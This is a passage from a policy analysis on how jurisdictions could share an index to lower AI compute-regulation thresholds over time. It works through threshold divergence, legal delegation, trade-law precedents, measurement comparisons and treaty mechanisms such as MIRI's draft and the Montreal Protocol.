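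Laws that copy the same threshold can diverge after they pass. Suppose California, South Korea and New York all start at 10^26. California then divides its threshold by 3 each year, South Korea divides by 6, and New York's legislature does nothing. After two years, California's threshold is 1.1 × 10^25, South Korea's is 2.8 × 10^24 and New York's is still 10^26, a 36-fold gap between the highest and lowest.

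Thresholds that start at different levels can even change places. Let jurisdiction A start at 10^25 and divide by 3 each year, while B starts at 10^26 and divides by 6. After t years, the ratio of B's threshold to A's is:

10 × (3/6)^t

| Year | A, divided by 3 | B, divided by 6 | B, if it uses A's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
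| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The thresholds cross after about 3.3 years. In the second year, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP is subject to duties in A but not in B. By the fourth year, a new model trained with 10^23 FLOP is subject to duties in B but not in A. Both regulators could have acted in good faith, because Ho and colleagues' curve fit supports a rate close to 3, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* supports 6.

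If B's threshold starts at ten times A's and both governments use the same index, it stays at ten times A's. A shared index therefore makes the thresholds change at the same rate, but they remain different. To set the same threshold, the governments would have to agree on which capability deserves regulation, and they can't settle that by measurement.

Even keeping the ratio fixed is open to a technical objection, because A's and B's original thresholds correspond to different capabilities, and the compute needed may fall faster for one than for the other. In MIRI's data, the rate of decline varied enormously between scores. If those differences are real, each threshold needs its own series, and a single index would preserve a tenfold ratio that no longer means anything. But much of the variation probably comes from having few models at each score, so two separate series might just add noise.

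### What governments would still have to align

Governments that share an index also have to agree on the date from which each law measures growth. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and California's law passed in September 2025. If the index were set to 1 at the end of 2023 and grew threefold a year, dividing both thresholds by it would immediately cut California's nearly sevenfold because of progress made before its law existed. To avoid this, each law has to divide by the growth since its own base date.

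A similar gap arises if one law uses the index value from the start of training and another uses the value on the day of release. If the two dates are nine months apart, the thresholds for the same model differ by a factor of 2.3.

The rules for counting compute differ too. The Korean draft safety notice, as BSA quotes it, counts data preprocessing and fine-tuning but lets companies leave out computation that did not materially improve the model. California's statute counts the original training run and later modifications but does not mention preprocessing. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the training run and 2 × 10^25 on preparing data would exceed 10^26 under the Korean draft but arguably stay below it in California.

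Even the unit can be misreported. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, mistakenly gives the Korean threshold in operations per second. To reach that threshold as written, a developer would need about 320 billion of the A100 chips mentioned earlier, all running at once.

Duties would also differ between jurisdictions with the same threshold. A developer with $50 million in revenue would have to meet only the lighter requirements in California, and none in South Korea if its model was not among the most advanced.

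Divergence would do limited harm, because a developer cannot escape a strict threshold by training elsewhere. The EU's Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and New York's law applies to those developed, deployed or operating in the state. A developer can, however, release a model later in the strict jurisdiction, or not at all. The main harm would be confusion. A company planning a year ahead would have to forecast several indices, and regulators who disagreed about a model would not know whether they disagreed about its danger or about how to calculate the index.

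### Writing an outside value into national law

The simplest way to share an index is for each legislature to refer to the custodian's latest value. The threshold then changes whenever the custodian publishes a new one. Critics can fairly object that this lets an unelected custodian make law, and that legislators would be approving numbers nobody has calculated yet.

How serious this is depends on how much the custodian can decide for itself. If it only applies a formula that the legislature has read, it resembles a statistics office whose price index is used to raise pensions. But a custodian that can choose a new benchmark, or change how it treats distilled models, is deciding which companies have duties.

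Courts have drawn a similar line. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice allowed the delegation of clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not of wide discretion. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), California's supreme court upheld a proposed local law that tied firefighters' pay in Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles. The court reasoned that Alhambra would have made the basic decision itself and that Los Angeles had its own reasons not to pay too much. An efficiency index would have less of that second protection, because everyone involved would know that its main use was regulation.

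The EU might need new legislation before it could refer to an outside value. Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to amend the threshold, and the Commission probably could not pass this power on by writing a formula into a single delegated act.

The arrangement in accounting is more cautious. A private board in London writes the standards that listed companies in the EU use for their group accounts, and the EU endorses each standard before it becomes law. In 2004 the EU endorsed a standard on financial instruments but left out parts of it. Endorsement works for rules that last many years, but it would be too slow for each new value of an index.

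A legislature could instead let each value take effect after 30 days unless the regulator objects and publishes its reasons. It could also limit how far the threshold may move, but too tight a limit would make the threshold lag behind the index. If the law lets the threshold fall by at most half each year and the index triples each year, the threshold will be about 3.4 times too high after three years.

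### Trade rules and the Codex precedent

Trade law can pressure reluctant governments to adopt a common value. The World Trade Organization (WTO) leaves product standards to other bodies, but its agreements give those standards some force. The best-known case is the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of voluntary food standards kept by a commission that two UN agencies founded in 1963. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety, a national rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A country that wants a stricter rule needs a scientific justification.

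This has sometimes changed what governments do. Codex allows several species of fish to be sold as "sardines" with a qualifying word, while the EU reserved the name for one species common in European waters. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO ruled that the EU should have used the Codex standard as the basis for its rule. The EU then changed the rule.

The dispute over beef went differently. In 1995 the Codex commission voted 33 to 29 to adopt limits for growth hormones in cattle. The EU had banned imports of beef from treated cattle since 1989, and it lost a WTO case in 1998 because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. It kept the ban anyway and accepted retaliatory tariffs for years. The narrow vote is a warning for a custodian, because governments start fighting over the content of a voluntary standard once it can decide trade disputes.

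In their present form, these rules would probably not apply to AI models. The agreement in the sardine case covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services also mentions international standards but gives them much less weight. The sardine rule also concerned what a product is and how sellers may label it, whereas a compute threshold determines which developers must test models and report to regulators.

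The WTO might also not recognise an OECD method as an international standard, because countries can join the OECD only by invitation. In 2012, in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that a standard was not international because the organisation behind it had the same restriction. A method approved by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose membership is open to standards bodies from every country, would have a better chance of recognition.

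Trade rules would also discourage only thresholds that are too low. If the shared index is 3 and a country divides by 6, its threshold is half as high as it should be, and foreign developers can complain of an unnecessary burden. If a country never adjusts its threshold, its regulations cover too few models, which is the failure indexing is meant to prevent, but no exporter has any reason to object. Finally, the WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked appointments to it, so the loser of a case can often avoid a binding result by appealing.

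### Comparing national measurements

The world's national measurement institutes accept each other's results while keeping their own. In 1999 the directors of 38 of them signed a mutual recognition arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). The institutes measure the same object or sample in turn and publish how far each result lies from a common reference value, along with its margin of error. Colleagues from other institutes review their methods. This lets a laboratory in one country rely on a calibration from another.

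National AI institutes could do the same with a set of openly available models. Each would estimate the index separately and then compare results. Suppose one institute gets 3.0 with a margin of 0.4, and another gets 3.4 with a margin of 0.3. The usual test combines the margins:

√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5

The two values differ by 0.4, which is within their combined margin of error, so each government could reasonably accept the other's threshold. If the second institute had got 4.0, the difference would be twice that margin, and the institutes would have to find out why their results differed.

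This approach is attractive mainly for political reasons. The American and Chinese measurement institutes both belong to the CIPM arrangement, and the American one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also houses the federal government's centre for testing AI. The arrangement is between institutes and doesn't bind governments, so joining commits a country to very little. A network of national AI institutes formed in 2024 has already run joint tests of models, though without China.

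Comparing national indices would reveal disagreements but not resolve them. Mass has an agreed definition, so if two institutes get different answers, they know that at least one has made a mistake. With algorithmic progress, one institute might be measuring catch-up progress and the other frontier progress, and both could be right. They would need to agree on a method before a comparison could show whether either had made a mistake, and by then they would be close to having a shared index.

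### Treaties that let a technical body move the limit

A treaty could bind governments more tightly than any of these arrangements. MIRI's technical governance team published a draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and let a technical body revise these limits as methods change.

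MIRI's draft shows why a strict treaty needs something like an efficiency index. If training efficiency tripled each year, the threshold for a ban meant to stop a fixed capability would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about 4.2 years, and all the training that was only monitored at the start would by then be illegal. The draft also tries to slow this growth by prohibiting research towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training. If that worked, the index would grow slowly and the limits would need few revisions. But the index would be least reliable when someone was cheating, because secret progress would not show up in published models.

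Changing the compute limit in a ban is a much bigger power than changing a reporting threshold. A body that lowers the limit from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP makes some planned projects unlawful, whereas a similar change under California's law would mean more transparency reports. The draft also relies on the United States and China to lead the coalition, and MIRI's team accepts that the political will for it does not yet exist.

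The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, is a more modest model that governments have used. Its parties can tighten limits on substances already in the treaty without a new round of ratification. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every party six months later. The parties can use the same procedure to change ozone depletion potentials, which compare the damage done by a tonne of each substance and so work much like index values.

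An AI treaty could use this kind of vote to adopt the method. Voting on each value would be too slow, because of the six-month wait and the time needed to call a meeting. Once the parties had approved a method, the technical body could publish values under it without another vote.

### Which powers take part

A shared index is most useful if the countries with the largest developers recognise it. None of the three bodies has both the American and the Chinese governments fully on board:

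| | OECD | Safety Report (2026 edition) | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | No government nominee; companies and academics contributed | Two experts; government voted against the appointments |
| China | Not a member | Government nominee | Two experts; government supports the Panel |
| EU | Most of its states are members; the Commission takes part | Nominee | Experts from its member states |
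| United Kingdom | Member | Nominee; hosts part of the secretariat | Government supports the Panel |
| India | Not a member; belongs to the linked partnership on AI | Government nominee | Has an expert on the Panel |

The table slightly overstates the reach of all three bodies, because taking part in a body's work does not mean accepting its numbers. Still, it suggests that the OECD and the UN Panel together would reach further than any one body.

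A US state such as California could refer to an international index even if the federal government ignored it. California has done something similar with carbon trading by linking its market to Quebec's. The federal government sued over the link in 2019, and a federal court ruled for California in 2020. But if Congress or a federal agency defined a frontier model differently, California's Department of Technology would have to recommend following that definition as far as the state law's purposes allowed. Congress could also override the state law altogether.

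### Why a state might want its own index

A government may care about a capability that the shared index doesn't measure. For example, a government worried about biological weapons wants to know how cheaply developers can train a model that is good at biology, which a general index would not show. The custodian could publish several series using the same method, and legislators could specify which one each law uses. This would not help a government if the capability it cares about is too sensitive to test in public.

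Secrecy is a harder problem. If the index follows the most efficient developer, publishing it reveals what that developer has achieved. Competitors could infer from an index of 5 on a base of 10^25 FLOP that someone has reached the reference capability with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A government might not want to disclose this about one of its own companies. The custodian could instead use the average of the best few developers, or wait some months before publishing. Either change would leave the threshold somewhat too high, but that is probably acceptable in exchange for access to the records.

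Some governments would want their own index so that they could favour their own industry. A government with several companies just below the threshold could choose a method that gave a low value and present the choice as technical. A shared index would remove this option. The government could still set a higher starting threshold, but a parliament or trading partner can see that one threshold is ten times another far more easily than it can spot a benchmark chosen to favour local companies.

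Governments may also worry about depending on a custodian that could lose its funding or fall under a rival's influence. Publishing the custodian's data and code would let a national statistics office check every value and take over the calculation if the series stops. The law should define in advance when the office can take over, since a government that could switch whenever it disliked a value would in effect have its own index.

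The best argument for separate indices is that an error in a shared one affects everyone who uses it. If the custodian publishes 6 when the right value is 3, every threshold that uses the index is half as high as it should be, and there is no other official series to compare it with. Several institutes working separately would be more likely to notice the error. If three institutes' estimates were each typically off by a factor of two, and their errors were independent, the geometric mean would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. A custodian could get this benefit by asking several institutes to measure separately and publishing a combined value.

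Agreement between national indices is informative only if their errors are independent. Three indices that all relied on Epoch AI's data would share its errors, so their agreement would mean little until governments paid for separate measurements.
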